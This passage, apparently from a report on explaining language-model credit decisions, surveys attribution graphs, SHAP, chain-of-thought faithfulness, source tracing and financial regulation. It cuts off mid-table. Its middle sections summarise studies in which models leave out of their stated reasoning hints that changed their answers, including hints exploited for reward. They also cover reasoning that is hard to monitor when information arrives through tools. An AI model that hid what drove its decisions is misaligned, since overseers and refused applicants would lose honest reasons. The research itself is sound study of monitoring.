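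There is some evidence that cross-attention affects the layout of a picture. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* describes Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that controls the attention maps to keep the layout the same when the user changes the text. Because this method intervenes on the generator itself, it provides stronger evidence than a heat map that merely matches the picture. It supports using the maps to study where things appear, but it doesn't validate every bright spot in a particular map.

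### Looking for concepts inside a network

Attention maps and saliency maps don't show the concepts that the model computes between its input and its output. These concepts are hard to find by looking at single neurons, because a typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons.

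A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It converts the numbers from one layer of the model into a much longer list in which nearly all entries are zero, then tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that list. In its basic form, training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ × sum of the entries in the long list

where λ sets the price of using more entries. Researchers call each entry a feature, but it is not an input like income, so "internal feature" is clearer here. An internal feature might be active on text about late payments, for example.

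People name an internal feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, and they can get the name wrong even when the subject is simple. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a model adds numbers, and could check their labels against every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A label like "doubts about the borrower" can't be checked against every possible case.

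Internal features can also be narrower than their names suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. In a diagram, a box labelled "say 'during'" usually combines several features that a researcher grouped by hand.

### How an attribution graph is built

In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to draw how internal features affect each other. An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are mainly the prompt's tokens, the active internal features and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

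1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It uses internal features to imitate the model's MLP layers, the parts that process each token separately. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has up to 30 million internal features.
2. Run the prompt through the original model and keep its attention weights fixed.
3. Replace the MLP layers with the internal features, and add an error node wherever these fail to match the original numbers. The result is a replacement model with exactly the same output on this prompt.
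4. Calculate each arrow by multiplying the activity of the first node by the strength of its connection to the second.
5. Remove the less influential nodes, then group and label the rest.

Fixing the attention weights makes the effects additive, so the total input to an internal feature is the sum of the effects shown by its incoming arrows. This restores one of the assumptions that don't hold for text, but only for a simplified copy of the model on a single prompt.

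A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so pruning does much of the work. The researchers first scale the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to 1. They then measure the influence between all pairs of nodes with

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is the table of scaled arrows and I is the identity matrix. A contains direct effects, A² contains effects through one intermediate node, and so on. Suppose "Texas" provides 60% of the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" provides 50% of the input to "Texas" and another 10% of the input to "say Austin" directly. The influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4. Pruning keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output.

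For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the researchers report how much of the explanation survives at four settings. Completeness is the share of influence that the visible nodes account for, with more weight on inputs to important nodes:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is easier to study than one with 236, but it leaves out much more of the calculation. The small regression doesn't require this trade-off. Each graph also covers only one token, so explaining a 400-token memo at the default size could take 400 graphs with about 22,000 nodes in total.

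### What an attribution graph leaves out

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published examples are successes, so they are not a representative sample.

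One reason is that the internal features imitate the model imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model by running it without the error nodes. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the prompts. The test was demanding because they had left out prompts on which the original model was very confident.

With the error nodes, the output matches the model's exactly, but nobody can interpret those nodes or trace them further back. In one representative graph, completeness was 0.80, but researchers could trace only 0.61 of the influence on the output back to the prompt. When they gave Claude a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

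Holding attention weights fixed leaves another gap in the graph. The researchers asked the model when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, including the correct one, (B) 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to an internal feature that marks text after a correct option. It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention. A graph of the credit memo could likewise link "refuse" to a word in the file without showing why the model drew on that word.

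Graphs normally show only active internal features, although an inactive one can be just as important. Claude has internal features for "can't answer" that become inactive when a familiar name appears. If Claude has little information about that person, it may then invent an answer. To explain the invented answer, a researcher has to find out what switched those features off, but the graph doesn't show them by default.

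Cross-layer transcoders improved on earlier transcoders, which treat each layer separately. For one prompt about capital cities, they shortened the average path between input and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Since then, Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, has published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* is one outside replication. These replications make it less likely that the graphs depend on one company's software, but a reproducible graph may still miss the important step.

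### Testing a graph by changing the model

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by changing features inside the original and observing the result.

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and it correctly added "Austin". It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. Their graph of the model's computation contained both routes. When the researchers suppressed the internal features for Dallas, those for Texas became less active and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, at least on this prompt.

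Another graph suggested that the model had planned a rhyme in advance, which is harder to guess from the output. The model had ended a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit", and the graph showed internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break before the second line. Changing the planned word at the line break changed the probability of the final word, but the same change at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method sometimes misses the plan.

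These interventions also have limits, because the researchers hold some layers at altered values during a test, which makes part of the agreement with the graph automatic. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the predicted influence between pairs of internal features with the measured effect of switching one off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The predictions were reasonably good for the next few layers but much worse further on. A graph is therefore useful for choosing which experiments to run, but its predictions still need to be tested.

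### SHAP on internal features

Internal features have values and often names, so one could try to rank them with SHAP. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 internal features on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters.

GPT-2 has no output for "positive review", so the researchers trained two small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal features. A logistic regression was right 76% of the time, and a small neural network that used 116 of the features was right 74% of the time. The researchers then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the classifiers' predictions.

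To check the scores, they changed internal features in GPT-2 itself and measured the effect on

score("wonderful") − score("awful")

where each score is the number from which GPT-2 calculates that word's probability. If SHAP had found the internal features that matter to GPT-2, changing the highest-ranked ones should have had the largest effects.

Across the 116 internal features, the size of the SHAP values correlated only weakly with the size of the effects, with a rank correlation of 0.26 for the regression and 0.28 for the neural network. The average SHAP values also did not reliably predict whether an internal feature made "wonderful" more or less likely. Yet on the neural network, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another much better than SHAP agreed with the effects, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore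 poor evidence that they are faithful.

The researchers also made known changes to sentences, either adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting the only word that expressed sentiment. They then tested whether the attribution scores could identify the internal features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. The deletions usually still affected the model's output, since GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of them. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many internal features, each by too little to detect.

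SHAP explained the added classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2. A classifier can rely on an internal feature that GPT-2 hardly uses, so these results don't show that SHAP calculated anything incorrectly. Similarly, when Chaduvula and colleagues used SHAP on a regression that predicted whether an agent would fail, it explained the regression rather than the agent. The GPT-2 study covers only one small model, one layer and one task, and the researchers say that it could have missed modest effects. But it does show that giving SHAP a list of named features is not enough to make its scores a faithful explanation of a language model.

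### From a picture to an experiment

Banks are becoming interested in these methods. *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) applies mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, to language models in finance. Tatsat and Shater are both quantitative analysts at Barclays, and in the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), they discuss using mechanistic interpretability to monitor AI.

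Monitoring may be a more realistic use of these pictures than explaining each memo. A bank with access to a model's weights could run the same 200 loan files before and after an update and compare which internal features are active. If a feature associated with late payments became much more active, the bank would know which memos to read first. An incomplete picture can still help, but seeing no change would not prove that the model behaves as before.

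To explain a particular refusal, the bank would need to test a prediction based on the picture. Suppose an attribution graph links the applicant's missed payment to the word "high" in "The applicant's debt is high". If the link is real, suppressing the model's internal features for missed payments should make "high" less likely, while suppressing unrelated features of similar strength should not. The applicant cares more about the recommendation than about one word, so the bank should also remove the missed payment from the file and generate a new set of memos to see whether the recommendation changes. It would then have to repeat these tests on other files, because the model may treat a missed payment differently when the rest of the file changes.

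## Can a model's stated reasons or its sources serve as the explanation?

A loan officer can ask a language model, unlike a regression, why it recommended a refusal and get a reply in seconds. The officer can also look for the documents behind a memo, in the applicant's file or in the model's training data. The reply and the documents are easy to read, but they may not accurately show how the model produced its output.

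### Reasons written after and before the answer

If the officer asks for reasons after the memo is finished, the model generates new text from the file, the memo and the question. This text comes too late to affect the recommendation, and it need not describe how the model reached the recommendation. It might only list reasons usually found in credit memos.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts an example from research on attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it combines a lookup of roughly similar sums with a more exact calculation. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one.

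Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of the reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the recommendation. But the applicant's file is also part of the input, and the answer can depend on it directly. The model might write at length about her debt and never mention her postcode, even though the postcode changed its recommendation.

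A model's written reasoning can also differ visibly from its calculation. Barez and colleagues describe errors that Arcuschin and others found in models' mathematics. For example, a model may calculate one side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, a few lines later without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

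### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out something important by adding an influence to the input themselves. Suppose a model recommends approving a loan, then recommends refusal after the bank adds the sentence "The branch manager thinks we should refuse" to the file. The manager's opinion very probably caused the change, so the bank can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

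Turpin and others used this design in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose the option in that position for the next question, even when it was wrong, and argued for it in detail without ever mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. (Elsewhere in their paper, Barez and colleagues describe the 36% as the share of answers that changed, which is a different quantity.)

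Both models are now old. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others tested the same idea on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length. Chen's team added six types of hint to questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. Barez and colleagues write that models usually chose the hinted answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

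*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises further results from that study. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers modestly raised the rates at which reasoning mentioned the hint, but they then levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for a reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

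Young ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints included:

- a Stanford professor's opinion
- a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- the answer that an automated grader supposedly expected
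- an answer from unauthorised access to the key.

The sixth hint only listed the wrong answer first. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. The other five hints did this in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about 34%. According to another language model used as a judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, with rates for individual models from 40% to 90%. Larger models did not do clearly better than smaller ones. The supposed earlier answer was acknowledged least often (36%) and the unauthorised access most often (79%).

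DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this study, compared with 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. The choice of judge does affect the results. A second procedure, which began with a keyword search, produced an overall rate of 83% and a rate of 97% for the professor's opinion, compared with 54% from the main judge for that hint. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's view. A bank therefore can't use these percentages as an error rate for its own memos, but in every version of the test, a substantial share of the reasoning left out something that had changed the answer.

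The part that users read may leave out more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer by where keywords from the hint appeared:

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Brevity may explain some of this gap. Young's prompts, for example, asked the model to select exactly one answer, which doesn't encourage it to mention what influenced the choice. Still, a bank that sees only the finished memo could miss an influence that was clear in the reasoning.

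### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests count an incomplete account as unfaithful. A transformer spreads its computation over many parallel operations, so a few paragraphs of prose must leave most of it out. The stated reasoning could omit the hint and still describe steps that mattered to the answer.

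The researchers tested this on three small models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did. So the reasoning had helped determine those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint. A separate analysis found that the hint influenced the answer partly through such reasoning.

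They also sampled the reasoning many times for each question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the options. Zaman and Srivastava take the higher chance of a mention with more attempts as a sign that the reasoning was often merely incomplete.

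This is weaker support than it looks, because many attempts can turn a small chance into a large one. If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

and the officer normally reads one memo, not 16. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint does not make the rest of the reasoning false. But if the branch manager's opinion changed the decision, an account that leaves it out fails the applicant, even if every sentence in it is true.

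### Do stated reasons help people predict a model?

A hint test checks for one omission. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answers, as Hase and Bansal had done for LIME and other methods. If a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is a missed payment, an observer who believes the explanation should be better at predicting the model's decision on a similar applicant who missed no payments.

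They turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and bank marketing, and put them to 18 models. For each case, they picked another that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer to the second case, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without. The measure is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

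If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Each model answered each case only once, so some answers may have differed by chance, and no explanation could have helped predict those.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced the explanations with ones from other models that had behaved in the same way on the question. These helped less, even when the other model was more capable. Self-explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the particular model, not just sensible reasons that any model could have given. This result is more favourable than that of AlMarri and colleagues, who found that models' claims about features often didn't match the measured effects. However, they had asked for a general label for each feature, while Mayne and colleagues asked for an explanation of one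 case.

Some explanations misled the predictors. In about 15% of cases with the smallest models and 7% with the most advanced ones, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men.

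On the income data, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education as when they did not. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect on the rate. The researchers conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features, rather than hiding a social bias. A lender might find this only partly reassuring, because income and debt would be among the most relevant features in its data.

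The predictors in this study were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tested people, and found that explanations made their predictions more accurate. The explanations also made people more confident, which is a risk when an explanation is misleading. The benefit varied with how the researchers had altered the questions.

### Reading the reasoning as working notes

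A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is an incomplete account. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) concludes from experiments that the reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, suggests thinking of the reasoning as a scratchpad. A model may not need one for an easy question, but it can't do a long calculation in a single step, so it has to write out some of the work.

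In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the reasoning that five models gave on difficult problems they had solved correctly. It scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and for coverage, meaning whether it contained every step a person would need to reach the same answer. All five models scored at least 95% of the maximum on both. The grader gave much lower scores when the researchers scrambled the text or removed steps, so it could detect at least these faults.

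High coverage shows that the text contains enough reasoning to reach the answer, but the model may have reached it another way. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores do not measure faithfulness. They also excluded easy tasks because the reasoning on those tasks may only justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Deciding on a loan from a few figures is probably closer to an easy task than to the competition mathematics in their tests.

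More recent results make the reasoning look less dependable when a model works as an agent. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences and checked whether the models stated in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor the answer to them. All 15 did so less often when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably remove the difference between tools and messages. A lending agent gets most of its information through tools, so an applicant's emails could affect its recommendation without the reasoning mentioning them. Models' reasoning may also be getting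 harder to monitor, since OpenAI's model card for its flagship GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

### Three meanings of "source"

Suppose the memo contains the sentence "Borrowers who spend more than a third of their income on debt default more often" and cites the bank's lending policy. People who ask for the source of this sentence could want any of three things:

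| Source | Question it answers | Direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Document that the memo cites | What supports the statement? | Read the document |
| Passage in the prompt | Which supplied text made the model write it? | Remove the passage and run the model again |
| Training example | Which text taught the model to write it? | Remove the example and train the model again |

A model writes a citation token by token, like the rest of the memo. The cited document may not exist, or may not support the claim. Even a correct citation doesn't show that the document affected the text. The model could have learned about debt and default in training, written the sentence from that, and cited the policy because credit memos usually cite one.

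Systems that search for documents and add them to the prompt make citations easier to check, because the officer can open the retrieved page. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that Singh and others list such retrieval among the ways to explain a single output, alongside attributions, explanations in prose and written reasoning. Retrieval explains the output only if the retrieved passage influenced it, which a deletion method such as ContextCite can test. A policy can support a statement without having caused it, as when deleting the policy leaves the sentence unchanged.

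### Influence functions

Retraining a large model without one document, just to see what changes, would be far too expensive. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

change in output ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples and z is the one to remove. ∇L(z) describes how the model's error on z changes with each parameter, and ∇f does the same for the output. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training error curves around the trained parameters. If it curves sharply, even a small change to the parameters would noticeably raise the error on the other examples, so removing one example has little effect.

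Suppose a bank's model has a single parameter, the risk of default it predicts for everyone. The bank sets it to the average over 100 past borrowers, 20 of whom defaulted, so the prediction is 20%. If the error is half the squared difference between prediction and outcome, H and ∇f are both 1. For a borrower who defaulted, ∇L(z) is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The formula estimates that removing this borrower changes the prediction by −0.8/100, from 20% to 19.2%. Recalculating the average without them gives 19/99, or about 19.19%.

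For a model the size of GPT-3, H would have about 3 × 10²² entries, one for each pair of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. Finding the most influential documents also requires calculating ∇L(z) for every candidate training document. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which large networks often haven't, so its estimate may differ from the result of retraining.

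Outsiders usually can't trace a model's training samples. Huang, Weng and Yang (2025) point out in *PXGen* that companies such as OpenAI and Google do not give access to their training process. *PXGen* also describes tracing all the training samples of a commercial model that learned from billions of them as unrealistic, or at least very laborious.

If a bank did have access, it could use influence functions to estimate which training documents most affected an output. When no sentence in the file accounts for a harsh remark about borrowers with missed payments, those documents might show where the model picked it up, which deleting text from the prompt can't do. However, thousands of similar documents may each have contributed a little, in which case the top ten would explain only a small part of the effect.

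### What a text match proves

Searching the training data for an answer's exact words takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo language models and finds passages in it that also appear word for word in the training data. It can do this because the institute publishes that data.

A match proves that the passage was in the model's training data. If the passage is long and unusual, the model has probably memorised it. But a phrase like "a history of late payments" must appear in many documents, and the model might have written it without any particular one of them. Finding no match proves little, because a model can paraphrase or translate a document. A match also isn't evidence that a statement is true, because copied errors match just as easily.

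OLMoTrace finds training documents that match the output's wording, while influence functions estimate how much each document affected the output, so the two methods can pick out different documents. An essay on household debt might have shaped how the model writes about borrowers even if it shares no sentences with the memo.

### Explaining an image generator by examples

Training examples are a natural way to explain a generated image, because people can compare images at a glance. An artist, for example, might want to know which paintings a generator drew on for a certain style. One method, VAE-TracIn, scores each training image's importance by tracking how the gradients of the error change during training, so it needs access to the training process.

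Huang and colleagues designed PXGen to avoid this. Users supply example images, which need not come from the training data, and the method sorts them by how the generator handles them. In one demonstration, the generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from those numbers. The researchers trained it on 4,000 handwritten zeros and showed it about 56,000 other digits.

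PXGen measured whether each digit's compressed form was typical of the numbers from which the generator normally makes images, and whether the reconstruction resembled the original. Some digits had a typical compressed form but were reconstructed to look like 0s. Others, including some 1s, had an unusual compressed form but were reconstructed well, even though the generator's training data contained no 1s. PXGen then picked a few representative images from each group to show the user.

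Huang and colleagues report that their method ran at least 100 times faster than VAE-TracIn. They describe the generator as a black box, but this demonstration uses the compressed numbers, which a commercial service would not normally reveal. The demonstrations also used small generators and simple images. They provide global explanations by showing which kinds of image a generator can reproduce, but don't identify the training images behind a particular picture.

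### Why a refused applicant still needs the factors

None of the three kinds of source identifies what counted against the applicant. A training document is about other people, and a cited policy applies to every borrower. A passage from her own file is more relevant, but it doesn't show which details counted against her.

Stated reasons at least take the form of an explanation. A memo can list a loan applicant's debt share and missed payment in order of their supposed importance, and a loan officer can read it without training. But other reasons might have sounded just as good. In an example from Admoni and colleagues, a model chose "windy" in answer to a question about sails. One of its explanations was that wind fills the sails, and another was about calm seas.

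A reader also can't tell from the memo whether its list of reasons is complete. If someone left a contribution out of the regression's bar chart, the rest would add up to the wrong total. Stated reasons have no total to check, so if the memo left out the branch manager's opinion, the remaining reasons would read just as well.

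## What explanation do regulators and affected people need?

Bank supervisors want to know whether a model is sound across all its decisions, while a refused applicant wants to know what counted against her. A bank can answer both questions with a regression, and can usually give a workable answer with boosted trees. Language models fit the existing rules less well, which is easiest to see in finance, where the rules are most detailed.

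### What supervisors ask of a model

Supervisors rarely ask for explainability by name, but they expect banks to manage model risk, which is the risk of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that only a couple mentioned explainability. The others imply it through their requirements. Many supervisors expect directors to understand a model well enough to challenge it. Developers have to document its theory, logic and limitations, and validators who did not build it have to judge whether it is conceptually sound. The bank could do all this for its loan regression in a few pages, but it could not document the logic of a language model, because nobody knows that logic.

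Banks also have to rate how risky each model is, and more complex models are rated riskier. Banks therefore face the strictest demands for explanation on the models that are hardest to explain, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find somewhat ironic.

Most banks buy their language models, which makes the problem worse. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because other companies had built it. Authorities disagree about what a bank should do in this position. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought model unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it, which, read strictly, would rule out every commercial language model.

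Banks can use SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals to explain models they can't interpret directly, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of such techniques. Explanations can be unfaithful to the model, unstable, or plausible but misleading, and no accepted measure shows whether they are correct. They may also not hold for a wider population. For example, debt may be the main factor for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones.

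The studies that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite for these limitations date from 2018 to 2022, before generative models came into general use. Supervisors who accept SHAP values for boosted trees therefore already accept imperfect explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that banks do not know how vendors trained their language models, and suggest that this may limit the models' use to low-risk activities.

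### Less explanation in return for safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors should sometimes accept a model that falls short of their explainability standards. The model would have to perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones, and the shortfall would have to be limited, given how risky the use is. In return, the bank would provide safeguards, such as:

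- frequent tests of whether the model's outputs are stable, including tests by outsiders
- continuous monitoring and human oversight
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme situations
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if it performs badly.

They suggest stricter limits for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow such models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a higher output floor. The international Basel III rules set this floor at 72.5% of the result of a standard formula. If the formula gives €100 million, the bank's own model can't lower the requirement below €72.5 million. With a floor of 85%, an error in a model nobody understands could lower it by at most €15 million.

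This trade-off is reasonable for the boosted trees. The bank can compare their accuracy with the regression's on past loans, and if the trees identify many more of the loans that later defaulted, supervisors can weigh that gain against the weaker explanation. The trade-off is harder to justify for the credit memo, because no simpler model can write one for comparison. The bank could instead test how well the language model predicts default, but the small models that AlMarri and colleagues tested predicted loan repayment only modestly better than guessing.

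The safeguards also protect the bank and its depositors more than the applicant. She cannot learn from a circuit breaker why the bank refused her, and a supervisor's waiver would not cancel her legal right to reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing model-risk guidelines do not explicitly cover a bank's responsibility to customers, and they think the guidelines should.

### The United States leaves generative AI out

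On 17 April 2026, three US banking agencies replaced their model-risk guidance, parts of which dated from 2011. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition covers the loan regression and the boosted trees, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules that are not based on such theory.

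The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. The OCC writes that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, and that it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its exclusion of language models therefore matters less than it would if the guidance were enforceable.

The agencies also withdrew the OCC handbook that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited as an example of an explainability standard. For models that were hard to evaluate, the handbook required someone to decide whether the level of explainability was appropriate for the use. In April the agencies said they would soon ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC's separate framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence*, partly fills the gap for national banks.

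### Singapore includes it

In mid-2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how selected banks managed AI. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) reports that all the banks had added explainability to their development standards. Developers generally had to identify a model's most important features, check that they made sense to the business, and justify any that did not. Some banks set a minimum level of explanation for each use. Credit decisions could require the strictest level, with a justification for every feature and a way for staff to see what drove any given prediction.

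These requirements assume that a model has a list of features. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) described boosted trees as explainable because analysts can extract the relative importance of their features. That is a lenient standard, since importance rankings often disagree. For generative AI, MAS found a "general lack of established methods" for explaining outputs.

The banks dealt with this mainly by restricting how they used generative AI. Most used it to assist staff and did not let it interact with customers unsupervised. Some were exploring systems that retrieve and cite internal documents, so that staff could check the answers. These controls can catch a false statement in a memo, but they do not show why the model recommended refusal.

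On 7 October 2026, MAS issued guidelines for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, which include generative AI and agents according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that they take effect in two phases:

| Date | What institutions should have in place |
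|---|---|
| 7 October 2027 | Oversight by the board and senior management, an inventory of AI uses, and risk assessments |
| 7 October 2028 | Controls over the whole life of an AI system, and the staff and technology to run them |

The Straits Times gives the second date as 8 October. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* lists transparency and explainability among the controls for the second phase, so institutions have two years to prepare.

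The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that an institution should assess how explainable another company's AI is before using it. If the institution cannot reduce the risks to a level it accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. Credit decisions require stronger controls, while basic policies are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings. The credit memo falls between these examples because it is a draft for staff to read, but a poor one could lead them to refuse someone a loan.

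MAS wants institutions to work out how best to meet its expectations, so a bank will have to decide for itself what counts as an adequate explanation of generated text. MAS found in 2024 that established methods were lacking, which will make that decision difficult. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit has a right to reasons, whatever kind of model the lender used. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require the lender to notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the required score is not enough.

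The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" can be enough. But the lender must give the actual reasons, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan.

For a scoring system, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. These are two baselines, and they can put the reasons in a different order. The applicant in the default regression has a debt-to-income ratio of 40%, one missed payment and five years in her job. Suppose that people who only just passed have an average ratio of 28%, 0.6 missed payments and eight years in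 the job. Her contributions to the log-odds of default are then:

| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
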